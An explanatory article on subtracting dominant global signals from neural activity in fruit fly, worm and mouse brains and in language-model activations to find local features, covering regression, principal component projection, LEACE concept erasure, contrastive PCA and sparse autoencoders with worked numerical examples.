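# Finding local specialised features in neural networks after removing dominant global signals

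## What does it mean to subtract a global signal and study what is left?

Brains and artificial neural networks often carry one signal that is much larger than the others. In *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* (2023), Schaffer, Mishra and colleagues found that when a fly runs, most of the cells that a microscope can follow in its brain change their activity along with the running. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan report that a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the language models they examined. A signal this large makes smaller ones easy to miss, such as the activity of a dozen cells or a model's response to one punctuation mark.

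Global signal subtraction is a method for finding local specialised features in a neural network. An analyst estimates the dominant global signal, subtracts the estimate from the recorded activity, and searches the rest for features. A feature is a unit or direction in the network that responds to an identifiable property of the input or task. It is local if it involves only a few units or occurs on only a few inputs.

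The word "global" can mean that a signal is widespread or that it accounts for most of the variance. Running in the fly is global in the first sense because a large part of the network shares it. It is also a behavioural state, a condition that lasts for some time and affects many behaviours at once. The dominant direction in a language model is global in the second sense. Much of its variance can come from extreme values in a few places, so it may not be widespread, and it may not reflect a state of any kind.

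### Units, tokens and the residual stream

A unit is the smallest part of a network that an analyst can record as a single number. In a brain it is a nerve cell, and in an artificial network it is one entry in a list of numbers that the network computes. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input, which might be 0.2 on the word "dog" and 3.1 on an apostrophe. The whole list, or vector, of these numbers is also called an activation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" only for values that have just come out of a nonlinear function, and "unit" or "dimension" for the rest. The broader definition of "unit" given here covers both.

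Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (an apostrophe is often a separate token). It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in interpretability research, has six layers and represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces a table of ten rows and 512 columns at each layer.

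Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. For example, if each token had two numbers instead of 512, an embedding of (1, 0) followed by layer outputs of (0, 2) and (−1, 1) would give a residual stream of (0, 3).

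Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so one large early addition can persist through all the later layers. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would leave its behaviour exactly the same, so researchers usually look for features among the stream's directions. The phrase "a few units" has an obvious meaning in a fly, where the units are cells, but not in the stream.

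### Variance, components and features

Variance measures how widely an activation is spread around its mean, and is calculated by averaging the squared deviations. A unit that takes the values 2 and 4 equally often has mean 3 and variance 1. The total variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its units.

*Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) defines principal components as new variables, uncorrelated with one another, that each capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Suppose two units produce the pairs (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on four inputs. The units mostly rise and fall together. The first principal component, PC1, is the diagonal along which both change equally. It holds 9 of the total variance of 10, and the perpendicular direction holds the other 1.

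Projecting an activation onto a direction gives the part of it that lies along that direction. For example, the projection of (4, 2) onto the diagonal is (3, 3). Subtracting that projection leaves (1, −1), which contains none of the shared rise. Statisticians would call (1, −1) a residual, and Schaffer and colleagues describe "residual" activity in the fly. But in a transformer, the "residual stream" is the full vector, including the dominant signal. "Remainder" is therefore the safer word for the activity left after subtracting the estimated global signal.

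Principal components can be poorly suited to small features. There are never more of them than there are units, they have to be perpendicular, and each one may involve every unit a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops these restrictions. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which discourages the use of many directions at once. One of the directions it learned responds mainly to apostrophes. On an automated score of how well a verbal description predicts a feature's activity, the learned directions beat principal components on average, although the advantage over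 other methods shrank in later layers.

Ablation means removing a feature or component to see how the network's output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, as expected from a feature that helps complete words like "let's". Delisle and Tan measure an SAE feature's importance by setting it to zero in the rebuilt activation and recording how much the language model's prediction error rises.

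Subtracting a global signal and ablation can use the same arithmetic, so they are easy to confuse. In ablation, the network goes on computing with the altered activation, whereas an analyst studying the remainder usually leaves the network untouched and subtracts the signal from a copy of its activations. A pattern found in that remainder describes the network's activity but does not show how the activity affects the output.

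### Global part, local part and noise

The model behind the method is a sum:

activity = global part + local part + noise

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, study a formal version of this problem. They write a table of data M as L₀ + S₀ + Z₀. L₀ has low rank, which means that each row is a combination of the same few patterns in different amounts. A state that raises one unit by 5 and lowers another by 2 whenever it is present is one such pattern. S₀ is sparse, which means that most of its entries are zero, but the others can be any size. Z₀ is noise in every entry, assumed only to have a limited total size. They prove that, under certain conditions, one can recover L₀ and S₀ from M alone with high probability and with an error proportional to that limit.

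A table with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and rank one, so the data can't determine which term it belongs to. Zhou and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the low-rank part spread over many rows and columns and that the nonzero entries of the sparse part fall at random positions. Neural data may not meet these conditions. A local feature that involves the same three units every time is not randomly placed, and it forms a low-rank pattern of its own. In many language models, the extreme values behind the dominant direction cluster in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, so the global signal is far from spread out. For data like these, the theorem is a useful way to think about the problem, but its guarantee does not apply.

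The noise term means different things for brains and models. In brain recordings, it includes measurement error from the microscope. An analyst can read a language model's activations directly from the computation, so the noise term is mostly whatever the other two terms don't describe, and some of it may be structure nobody has identified yet.

The sum also assumes that the state adds the same amount to a unit whether or not a local event is going on. If running doubled a cell's response to an odour, the sum would have no term for the doubling, and the response would still depend on running after the subtraction. A transformer's residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, but a single layer can compute its output from the state and the local feature jointly, so their effects may not simply add.

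An example shows what subtraction achieves when the model holds. Suppose a state *s* is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and enters a unit with weight 5. It moves the unit between +5 and −5, contributing a variance of 25. A local event, independent of the state, raises the unit by 2.5 on one input in five, contributing a variance of 2.5² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. Because the contributions are independent, their variances add up to 26, and the event accounts for 1/26 of the total, about 4%. Subtracting 5*s* leaves the unit at 0 without the event and at 2.5 with it, so the event accounts for all of the remaining variance.

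The event raises the unit by 2.5 both before and after subtraction, so someone who already knew when to look could have found it in the raw data. Subtraction helps people who don't know when to look, because common search methods rely on shares of variance or on correlations. For example, suppose three units each have weight 5 on the state. A and B share one local event, and C has an independent event of the same size. In the raw activity, A has a correlation of 1 with B and 0.96 with C, a difference that is easy to miss in a short, noisy recording. After subtraction, the correlations are 1 and 0.

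This example simplifies the task by assuming that the weight is known and there is no noise. Noise with variance 1 would remain after the subtraction, so the event would account for only half of the remaining variance. Estimating the weight as 4 would cause a similar problem even without noise, because part of the state would remain, with the same variance as the event, 1.

The same arithmetic distorts a popular measure of quality, variance explained, which is the share of the variation in activity that a model or reconstruction reproduces. A reconstruction of the unit that ignored the local event would score 96%. Delisle and Tan report a far more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The variance outside PC1 was only about a tenth of one per cent of the total, so missing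 a third of it barely lowered the overall score.

### Three aims, one operation

People subtract for different reasons, and the reason decides what they keep and how they can tell whether the subtraction worked.

Some researchers subtract a global signal only to clean a measurement. Schaffer and colleagues, for instance, included separate terms for slow drift in the regression they fitted to each fly cell. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the activity along these vectors. So they recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, took enough of the top principal components to cover half the variance, and projected these out of the emotion vectors. This removed some of the fluctuation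 from token to token, and the qualitative findings also held without it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) applies a similar step to other language models, using 12,810 neutral examples. It cautions that the step may also discard information relevant to sentiment, so it compares results with and without it.

Delisle and Tan remove PC1 to expose small features. They train the SAE on the remainder so that it does not use its limited number of active directions to rebuild one large signal. They add the PC1 part back before the rebuilt activation returns to the language model, because the model uses it. The search for small groups of cells in the fly has the same purpose. A sensible test for both is whether the features reappear in a second training run or a second animal.

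Subtraction can also isolate the state itself, by removing the background that many conditions share. Before any cleaning, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the model's activations over stories about one emotion and subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions. This cancels whatever the stories share as stories, so the vector for "desperate" keeps what distinguishes desperation from the other emotions. Zhou and colleagues also aim to recover the low-rank part, and they treat the sparse part as gross error. If the state has been isolated, pushing the model's activations along its vector should change the model's behaviour. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a push along the "blissful" vector made the model prefer activities that it had otherwise ranked lower. Finding tidy local features in the remainder is not evidence that the state has been isolated.

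## What did the method find in animal brains?

Schaffer and colleagues demonstrated the method most fully, carrying out every step on the same fruit fly recordings. They estimated the global signal from video of each fly's behaviour, removed it, and searched the remaining activity for small groups of cells. Brain-wide recordings from worms, mice and other flies confirm that movement has a very broad signal, but offer less evidence about what remains once that signal is removed.

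### Recording the cells and the behaviour

Schaffer and colleagues fixed each fly's head under a microscope and rested its legs on a ball that turned when the fly ran. The fly's nerve cells produced two fluorescent proteins in their nuclei. The green one brightens when calcium rises, as it does when a cell is active, and the red one glows steadily. The microscope scanned the top third of the central brain about ten times a second. The researchers used the red glow to locate cells and correct for movement of the brain, and measured each cell's activity as the ratio of green to red. After discarding cells that still moved too much, they had an average of 1,419 cells per fly, including nearly all of those within 70 micrometres of the upper surface.

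Nuclei are easy to tell apart, so the team could follow single cells. But calcium in the nucleus lags behind a cell's electrical activity, so the recordings blur fast events and can miss small ones. The team could not see the lower two-thirds of the central brain, and they left out the Kenyon cells, a large class involved in learning, because the green protein was too faint in them.

A second camera filmed the fly at 70 frames per second, and software tracked eight points on its legs and abdomen. A classifier trained partly on 33,756 hand-labelled frames used the motion of these points to estimate the probability that the fly was running, grooming its front, grooming its back, bending its abdomen or keeping still. On average, the flies spent half their time still and 19% of it running, and a recording lasted 18 minutes.

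In one fly, the mean activity of all the cells correlated with running at 0.90, after the team smoothed the running record over about six seconds. Movement of the brain inside the head does not explain this, because that movement correlated with running at only 0.02, even before correction. But this fly ran more than any other in the study, so 0.90 is closer to a best case than a typical value.

### A separate estimate for each cell

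Subtracting the brain-wide average from every cell would have been simpler, but it would have treated all cells alike, and in human brain scans that kind of step can create false negative correlations. Schaffer and colleagues instead used regression to predict each cell's activity from the behaviour on film:

predicted activity = slow drift + sum over behaviours of (weight × smoothed behaviour)

Smoothing replaces the probability of running at one moment with a weighted average over nearby moments. The weight given to behaviour *t* seconds earlier is

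exp(−|*t* − φ| / τ) / (2τ)

The time constant τ sets the width of the average, and the lag φ sets its centre. A cell with a τ of one second follows individual bouts of running, while one with a τ of 40 seconds follows how much the fly has run recently. The regression fitted τ, φ and the weights separately for each cell, and a weight could be negative if the cell became less active when the fly ran.

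About 41% of cells had a time constant (τ) under four seconds and 31% had one above 20 seconds, with fewer in between. Running has two timescales similar to these, because a bout lasts a few seconds but the tendency to run lasts much longer. Behaviour explained about as much of the activity of slow cells as of fast ones. If the team had subtracted one running signal with a short time constant from every cell, much of the state signal would have stayed in the slow cells, which might then have looked like a specialised group.

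Running and nuclear calcium both change slowly, so they can line up by chance over 18 minutes. To guard against this, the team shifted the behaviour record by between a third and two-thirds of the recording, wrapped the end round to the beginning, and refitted the regression. The shifted record has the same bouts and slow changes, but it no longer matches what the fly was doing at the time. Shuffling single frames would have removed the slow changes too, and made almost any slow cell look significant.

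Each cell's real fit was accepted only if it explained more variance than all five shifted fits. This is a lenient test for a single cell, since a cell with no relation to behaviour would pass about one time in six. The conclusion about the population is safer because the activity of most cells followed running.

On average, behaviour explained 39% of the variance in a cell's activity, leaving 61% as the remainder. It explained more in flies that ran more. Running therefore accounts for a much smaller share of the variance than the dominant direction does in the language models of the previous section, so it obscures local activity less.

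The broad signal does not accompany every behaviour. Only 2 to 3% of cells had both a short time constant and an appreciable weight for either kind of grooming. Among fast cells, front grooming accounted for 18% as much variance per unit of time as running did. When the team removed the ball, the flies flailed their legs in the air, which engaged the brain as broadly as running. Of the fast cells with a clear weight for running, 59% had an equally large weight for flailing. The global signal may therefore represent vigour or arousal rather than running itself.

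A regression can only remove behaviour that was measured. The team checked whether its behaviour categories were too coarse by replacing them with the 16 coordinates of the tracked points. The coordinates explained more variance, as a larger set of predictors nearly always does, but they outperformed time-shifted fits by about the same margin as the categories had. This suggests that the categories captured most of the useful information from the camera. They could not capture behaviours that the tether prevented, such as extending a wing, and the regression had no term for hunger or any other unmeasured condition.

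### What the remainder contained

In every cell, the remainder's value at one moment helped to predict its value a second to a minute later, so it was not just measurement noise. Schaffer and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the remainder. The first ten components, or modes, accounted for 62% of its variance, and each later one for at most 2%. Since the remainder made up about 61% of the total variance, those ten modes accounted for roughly 38% of the total, about as much as behaviour did.

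Adding a mode always improves the fit to the data that produced it, even if the mode describes only noise. The team therefore found the modes from 80% of the time points and calculated the likelihood of the other 20% given those modes. A mode improves the fit to the held-out data only if its pattern occurs there too. The best number of modes averaged 41.5 per fly, and many of these modes explained very little of the variance. The check is weaker if held-out frames lie between frames used for fitting, because a slow calcium signal barely changes from one frame to the next.

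The leading modes were also small in the number of cells they involved. If *v* stands for the weight of each cell in a mode, the number of cells that matter is roughly

(Σ*v*²)² / Σ*v*⁴

The first two modes had an average score of about 18, the same as a mode with equal weights on 18 cells and zero on all others. A mode with random weights drawn from a bell curve would score about 470, or about a third of the population. One mode in one fly involved fewer than five cells. Later modes spread over more cells, so the strongest patterns were also the most compact.

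Compactness alone could be misleading, because principal component analysis favours units with large fluctuations, and a few erratic cells can produce a compact mode by themselves. As an independent check, the team folded each brain map along the midline, so that mirror-image cells overlapped, and measured the distances between the cells with large weights. These cells were closer together than random sets of the same size. Similar maps also appeared in different flies, although not always in the same order of importance. Erratic cells would be unlikely to produce these results.

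To find still smaller groups, the team used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar cells, then joins the resulting groups until all the cells form one tree. Clustering produces groups even from noise, so this step needed held-out data as well. The team built the tree from 80% of the time points and used the rest to test whether the members of a group resembled one another more than the members of random sets of the same size, drawn from the next larger group in the tree.

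Many pairs of cells passed the test, and most of these pairs were closer together than chance would predict. A tree of 1,419 cells has 1,418 branch points, so a 5% threshold could let dozens of false groups through. The cells' positions are again more persuasive evidence, because the clustering didn't use them. The folded distance counts both adjacent and mirror-image pairs as close, but mirror-image pairs are stronger evidence. Adjacent cells may resemble each other only because light from one leaks into the measurement of the other, and light can't leak across to the matching spot on the other side of the brain.

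Some of the significant groups were large, and one contained more than half the cells in a fly. The activity left after the regression therefore still held broad structure as well as local features. Some of this broad structure may be related to behaviour in ways too complex for the regression to capture. For example, the remaining activity rose slightly just before a still fly began to run, though no particular set of cells reliably marked the change.

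Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the smallest groups may correspond to genetically defined cell types, most of which have between one and ten cells on each side of the brain. Their clusters had a similar distribution of sizes, but this doesn't show which cluster corresponds to which type. More direct evidence comes from the pars intercerebralis, a region near the midline whose cells release peptides, which are small signalling molecules. Many cells there go quiet when the fly runs, and some of them form a compact cluster that recurs across flies. The team made only two known cell types from this region glow, Dilp and Dh44, and found that many of these cells also went quiet during running. This makes a link between the cluster and these cell types plausible, but the evidence is limited to the cells' location and their response to running, and the subtraction removes that response from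 their activity.

### Does the remainder change with the state?

If brain activity is simply a global part plus a local part, local patterns should look much the same whether the fly is running or still. A pattern that appeared in the remainder only during running would be either a local process that depends on the fly's state or part of the global state that the subtraction missed.

The team sorted the remaining activity by behaviour and fitted one set of modes to the running periods and another to the still periods. Each set explained about 75% as much variance in the other state as in its own. This indicates a large overlap, because modes always fit the data they came from best, and some loss would occur even between two still periods. Correlations between individual pairs of cells were also similar in the two states, with no pair standing out.

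About 38 modes were reliable in the still periods, compared with 20 in the running periods. Between 21 and 23 were reliable across both, so running seems to have had few patterns of its own. Brain activity may really be more varied during stillness, but the flies also spent more than twice as long still as running, and a longer record gives weak modes a better chance of passing the held-out test.

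Schaffer and colleagues conclude that behavioural state has only a modest effect on the structure of the remainder. This supports the additive model for spontaneous activity, but it does not settle whether running changes how strongly a cell responds to an odour or an image, since the experiment was about spontaneous behaviour. Kaplan and Zimmer (2020), in *Brain-wide representations of ongoing behavior*, review evidence that running strengthens visual responses in mice through a chain of inhibitory cells.

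### Specialised cells carry the global signal too

Flies have three cells on each side of the brain that command egg-laying. Schaffer and colleagues made two of the three on each side glow and recorded them in seven flies on the ball. No fly laid eggs. The cells were mostly quiet while the flies kept still and became more active when the flies ran, and running explained more of their activity than expected by chance. Someone with only these recordings might well have labelled them running cells.

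In the remainder's clusters, cells that belonged to significant pairs had the same spread of correlations with running as the whole population. The subtraction therefore splits each cell's activity into a global part and a local part, rather than sorting the cells themselves into global and local ones. Both parts can be large in the same cell.

The global signal may also be useful to the fly. A circuit for egg-laying might use information about whether the animal is running, and Schaffer and colleagues suggest that running provides this kind of context to circuits across the brain. If so, something downstream must stop the extra activity from triggering the behaviour that each circuit controls. They did not test either idea by removing the running signal from live cells.

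### Other flies, worms and mice

In an earlier fly experiment, *Fast near-whole–brain imaging in adult Drosophila during responses to stimuli and behavior*, Aimon, Katsuki and colleagues (2019) recorded nearly the whole brain, but measured regions of tangled nerve fibres rather than single cells. Walking accounted for 37% of the variance in mean brain activity across six flies, with wide differences between them. In the fly that ran most, the correlation was 0.90, equivalent to 81% of the variance, though the two analyses smoothed their data differently. Activity also rose during walking in a fly with impaired vision, so the sight of the moving ball was not the cause. Grooming affected activity only locally.

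Aimon and colleagues also found local structure without first subtracting the walking signal. They ran principal component analysis on the full recording, followed by independent component analysis, which looks for sources that vary as independently as possible. Many of the resulting maps matched anatomical structures, and a few matched specific neuron types. Some components tracked turns to the left or right. So local features in the fly can be found with or without subtraction, and only a comparison on the same recordings could show how much subtraction adds.

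The follow-up study *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* (Aimon, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that the first principal component of the fly's brain activity closely tracked walking. Walking explained about 20% of the variance in a typical region. Activity in most regions was similar during spontaneous and forced walking. This suggests that sensation from the moving legs is a major source of the signal, although activity in a few regions rose before spontaneous walks began.

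The fly studies agree that a broad signal accompanies walking or running but not grooming. They differ on flailing. Aimon, Cheng and colleagues found that its signal was less consistently widespread than the signal for walking. That team also found that every region was more active during walking, whereas the single-cell recordings include many cells that go quiet. Much of this second difference is probably due to resolution. In the pars intercerebralis, cells that go quiet are next to cells that become active, so an average over the region hides the quiet ones.

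Worms also have a broad movement signal, but it appears to have a different origin. Kaplan and Zimmer describe recordings by Kato and colleagues from the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which activity across much of the nervous system tracked whether the worm was moving forwards, reversing or turning. The same coordinated patterns continued in worms that could not move, so sensation from the moving body cannot be their source. The patterns for reversing persisted even when the experimenters inhibited AVA, a neuron the worm needs to reverse. In freely moving worms with AVA inhibited, the other reversal neurons became active, but the worm stopped instead of reversing. Two signals can therefore look equally global even though one is largely feedback from movement and the other resembles a command to move.

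Larval zebrafish are an exception. Brain-wide studies of them had found behaviour signals mainly in the hindbrain and in scattered clusters elsewhere, but most of the fish could barely move during the experiments.

For the mouse, Kaplan and Zimmer compare three large studies and report that between 20% and 50% of the explained variance in neural activity reflected ongoing behaviour, depending on the measure. The fly's 39% is a share of the total variance, so the figures are not directly comparable. One of the three studies, by Stringer and colleagues, found that activity in the primary visual cortex tracked running, whisking and pupil size in complete darkness. When the mice viewed natural images, the same area carried at least as much information about movement as about the images. Different movements explained different parts of the activity, so a regression on running speed alone would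 leave activity related to whisking and other facial movements in the remainder, where an analyst could mistake it for local features. As in the fly, there is some evidence that behaviour-related activity and the remaining activity coexist without much interference. Schaffer and colleagues point out that the two lie along perpendicular directions in mouse cortex.

The largest survey of the mouse brain comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trained 139 mice on one task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct choice, or a burst of noise and a delay for a wrong one. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports four main analyses of 62,857 well-isolated neurons from 201 regions. Decoding tests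 whether a variable can be predicted from the activity of a region's cells. The single-cell test compares trials that differ in one variable but match in the others. The pooled test combines cells from all the mice and measures how much a region's average activity differs between two conditions. An encoding model fits each neuron's activity from the events of the task and the movement of the wheel. It gives the size of each effect but no test of significance, so it has no column in the table below.

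| Variable | Decoding | Single-cell test | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the image | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Coming choice | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |
| Wheel speed | 163 | not run | not run |

*Number of regions, out of 201, with a significant result, from Angelaki and colleagues.*

Decoding detects wheel speed and trial outcome in nearly every region, but the side of the image in only a fifth of them. The single-cell test detects the image signal in just 19 regions and 0.5% of all neurons, partly because it excludes cells that seemed to follow the image only because the image was linked to the mouse's choice. Yet the pooled test detects the image in 104 regions, almost as many as the choice. A signal looks less local when the test is more sensitive to weak activity spread over many cells.

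The broad signals are not easy to interpret either. A mouse licks when it gets water, and Angelaki and colleagues suspect that licking accounts for much of the apparent reward signal. They also tried to decode wheel speeds taken from other sessions, some of them with other mice. This partly worked because the wheel speeds up and slows down in much the same way every time. They subtracted this chance-level performance from their scores to guard against accidental matches like those found in the fly using time-shifted records.

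The mouse survey supports the idea that broad and narrow signals coexist in a brain, but it does not test the full method because its main analyses did not remove the movement signal and search what was left. More than half the neurons in most regions responded to some aspect of the task, but the variables in the encoding model explained only a small part of single neurons' activity. Angelaki and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from movements unrelated to the task, such as fidgeting. Subtracting only the activity explained by the task variables would leave these movement signals in the data, and they can be as widespread as the running signal is in the fly.

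## How can the global signal be subtracted?

If x is an activation and g is an estimate of its global part, the remainder is

x′ = x − g

Subtraction methods differ in how they obtain the global signal, g. Some use a record of the state, such as video of a running fly. Others use the directions with the most variance in the data, or a second data set that contains the global signal but not the local features. Each method has a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers much less than complete removal of the state.

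### Subtracting what a label predicts

If every input has a state label, the simplest estimate comes from averages. Let m be the mean activation over all inputs and mₛ the mean over inputs in state *s*. Then

x′ = x − (mₛ − m)

After the subtraction, every state has the same mean activation. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method described below, proves that equal means are necessary and sufficient to prevent linear prediction of the state. A linear predictor takes a weighted sum of the units' activations and adds a constant. When the means are equal, no such predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual training losses, squared error and cross-entropy.

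If every state has the same mean activation and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can do better than a constant. A linear predictor's average prediction for a state is its prediction for that state's mean activation, so equal means give every state the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a state is at least the loss of that average prediction, so always predicting the average does at least as well. The means are equal exactly when every unit has zero covariance with every label.

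Regression extends this to states that vary in strength, overlap or act with a delay:

xₜ = b + Σⱼ Bⱼsₜ₋ⱼ + remainder

Here sₜ lists the state measurements at time *t*, and Bⱼ holds the weight of each measurement on each unit at lag *j*. A negative *j* allows activity to precede the behaviour. If the weights are fitted by least squares, the remainder is uncorrelated, on the fitting data, with every measurement at every lag in the sum. It may still be correlated with measurements at other lags or with nonlinear functions of a measurement, such as its square.

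Each lag needs its own weight for every behaviour, so five behaviours at 20 lags need 100 weights per unit. Fitting 100 irrelevant predictors to 1,000 independent samples would remove about 10% of a unit's variance by chance. Schaffer and colleagues used far fewer parameters by fitting one time constant and one lag per cell, but this assumes that the effect of behaviour fades exponentially.

When the measurements are labels coded as 0 or 1, regression without lags gives the same remainder as subtracting state means. *LEACE* proves that, of all remainders with zero covariance with the labels, this one is closest to the original in mean squared distance. But the analyst needs a label for every input, including new ones.

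The label also has to be accurate. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) studies medical models that combine raw data with an expert's summary of it. The paper warns that regressing out a noisy stand-in for a signal can leave a noisy copy of the signal behind. In its toy example, one signal has a correlation of 0.7 with its stand-in, so regression would remove 49% of the signal's variance, and the remainder would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the signal.

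### Projecting out the largest components

Without a label, an analyst can remove the top *k* principal components. If U is a matrix whose columns are these components, each of length 1, and x has had its mean subtracted, then

x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x

The identity matrix I leaves x unchanged. Uᵀx measures how much of x lies along each component, and multiplying by U rebuilds that part of the activation. Subtracting it from x leaves nothing along the columns of U, even for new inputs. On the data used for fitting, no other *k* directions would have removed more variance. Neither property guarantees that the removed part represents a state.

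*LEACE* shows why this matters with a data set of four points. The data set has two units and two independent signals, the state *s* and the feature *f* that an analyst hopes to find. Each signal is either +1 or −1. Unit 1 equals *f* and unit 2 equals *f* + *s*, so the state moves the activity along the axis of unit 2, while the feature moves it along the diagonal. The total variance is 3, of which the feature contributes 2 and the state contributes 1.

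PC1 lies between the two directions, at (0.53, 0.85), and explains 87% of the variance. The feature accounts for 72% of PC1's variance, although an analyst might mistake PC1 for the state.

| *f* | *s* | Original activity | State means subtracted | PC1 projected out | State direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (−0.17, 0.11) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.72, −0.45) | (1, 0) |
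| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.72, 0.45) | (−1, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0.17, −0.11) | (−1, 0) |

*Remainders of the four-point data set under three methods of subtraction.*

Subtracting each state's mean recovers the feature exactly in both units. Projecting out PC1 instead leaves mostly the state, which accounts for 72% of the variance in the remainder, up from a third in the original data. The sign of unit 1 then gives the state on every input, and no threshold on the remainder gives the feature.

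For the last column, U in the projection formula is instead the difference between the two state means, scaled to length 1. This removes the state completely, but it also removes the feature from unit 2, because the feature affects that unit too.

### Whitening and least-squares concept erasure

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) avoids some of this damage by taking account of how the units vary together. One of its steps is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations,

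z = C^(−1/2)(x − m)

Whitening divides the data's value along each principal component by that component's standard deviation. A component with variance 100 shrinks tenfold, and one with variance 0.01 grows tenfold. This removes no direction, and the analyst can reverse it if every direction originally had some variance. A linear predictor can therefore read the state from whitened data as easily as from the original.

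Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so a dominant signal no longer has an advantage in a search that favours large variance. But it also amplifies tiny, noisy directions relative to the rest. Delisle and Tan cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made SAE features better at detecting concepts but made the SAEs' reconstruction of the activations less accurate.

LEACE whitens the activations, finds the directions that covary with the label, reverses the whitening for that part alone and subtracts it:

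r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the label. For a state with two values, the formula simplifies. If c lists each unit's covariance with the label, and C has an inverse,

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀC⁻¹(x − m)] / [cᵀC⁻¹c]

The fraction is a rescaled linear prediction of the state from the activation, and c converts it into an effect on each unit. In the four-point example, c is (0, 1) and the fraction equals unit 2 minus unit 1, which is *s*. Subtracting it from unit 2 leaves (*f*, *f*), the same result as subtracting each state's mean. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for projecting out the state direction. Real activations rarely predict the state perfectly, so LEACE usually has to change them more than a subtraction that uses the true labels does.

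Fitting LEACE requires labels, but applying it does not. The edited activations have the same mean in every state on the fitting data, and *LEACE* proves that no other linear map plus a constant achieves this with a smaller mean squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a label with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space. The same paper describes SPLINCE, a variant that gives the same linear guarantee while preserving the activations' covariance with a second label that matters for a task.

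The number of dimensions removed can depend heavily on the method. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on, 18 classes) from BERT, an early transformer. Its method removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the directions it uses, removed 360, and a classifier could still do better afterwards than always guessing the most common class.

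They then erased part of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA-7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal projection that also guarantees equal means. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. With SAL alone, the model would have seemed far more dependent on part of speech than the LEACE result suggests.

LEACE can be numerically unstable because its projection is oblique and can lengthen vectors. At some layers of some models, repeated erasure made the activations grow until the computation failed. The researchers solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, just enough to stop the total variance from rising.

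### Using a reference data set

A second data set can help to define the background without labelling any state. The simplest way is to compute U from text that lacks the features of interest. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did this in two open models, following the cleaning step that Sofroniew and colleagues used for emotion vectors. Their components came from 40 averages, one for each neutral story. If u is a raw emotion vector and p₁ to p_K are these components, the cleaned vector is

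v = u − Σₖ (u · pₖ)pₖ

This projection is the same as the earlier one, except that U comes from a different source. A direction that varies only with emotion should not be among the components, so the projection is less likely to remove it than if U came from the emotional stories. But forty averages can supply at most 39 components, and background variation along directions outside U stays in the data.

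Projection either removes a direction or leaves it alone. Contrastive PCA, from Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, instead penalises directions according to how much they vary in the background. If C_X is the covariance of the data under study and C_Y that of the background, it finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises

vᵀC_Xv − α vᵀC_Yv

The first term is the variance of the target data along v, and the second is the penalty. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of C_X − αC_Y. With α = 0, the method is ordinary principal component analysis. As α grows without limit, the method allows only directions along which the background does not vary.

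In the four-point example, suppose only the state varies in the background recording, with variance 1. An α of 0 gives PC1, an α of 1 gives the diagonal, and a very large α gives the axis of unit 1. Activity along the axis of unit 1 reflects only the feature. The feature moves the activity along the diagonal, but activity measured along the diagonal still includes some of the state.

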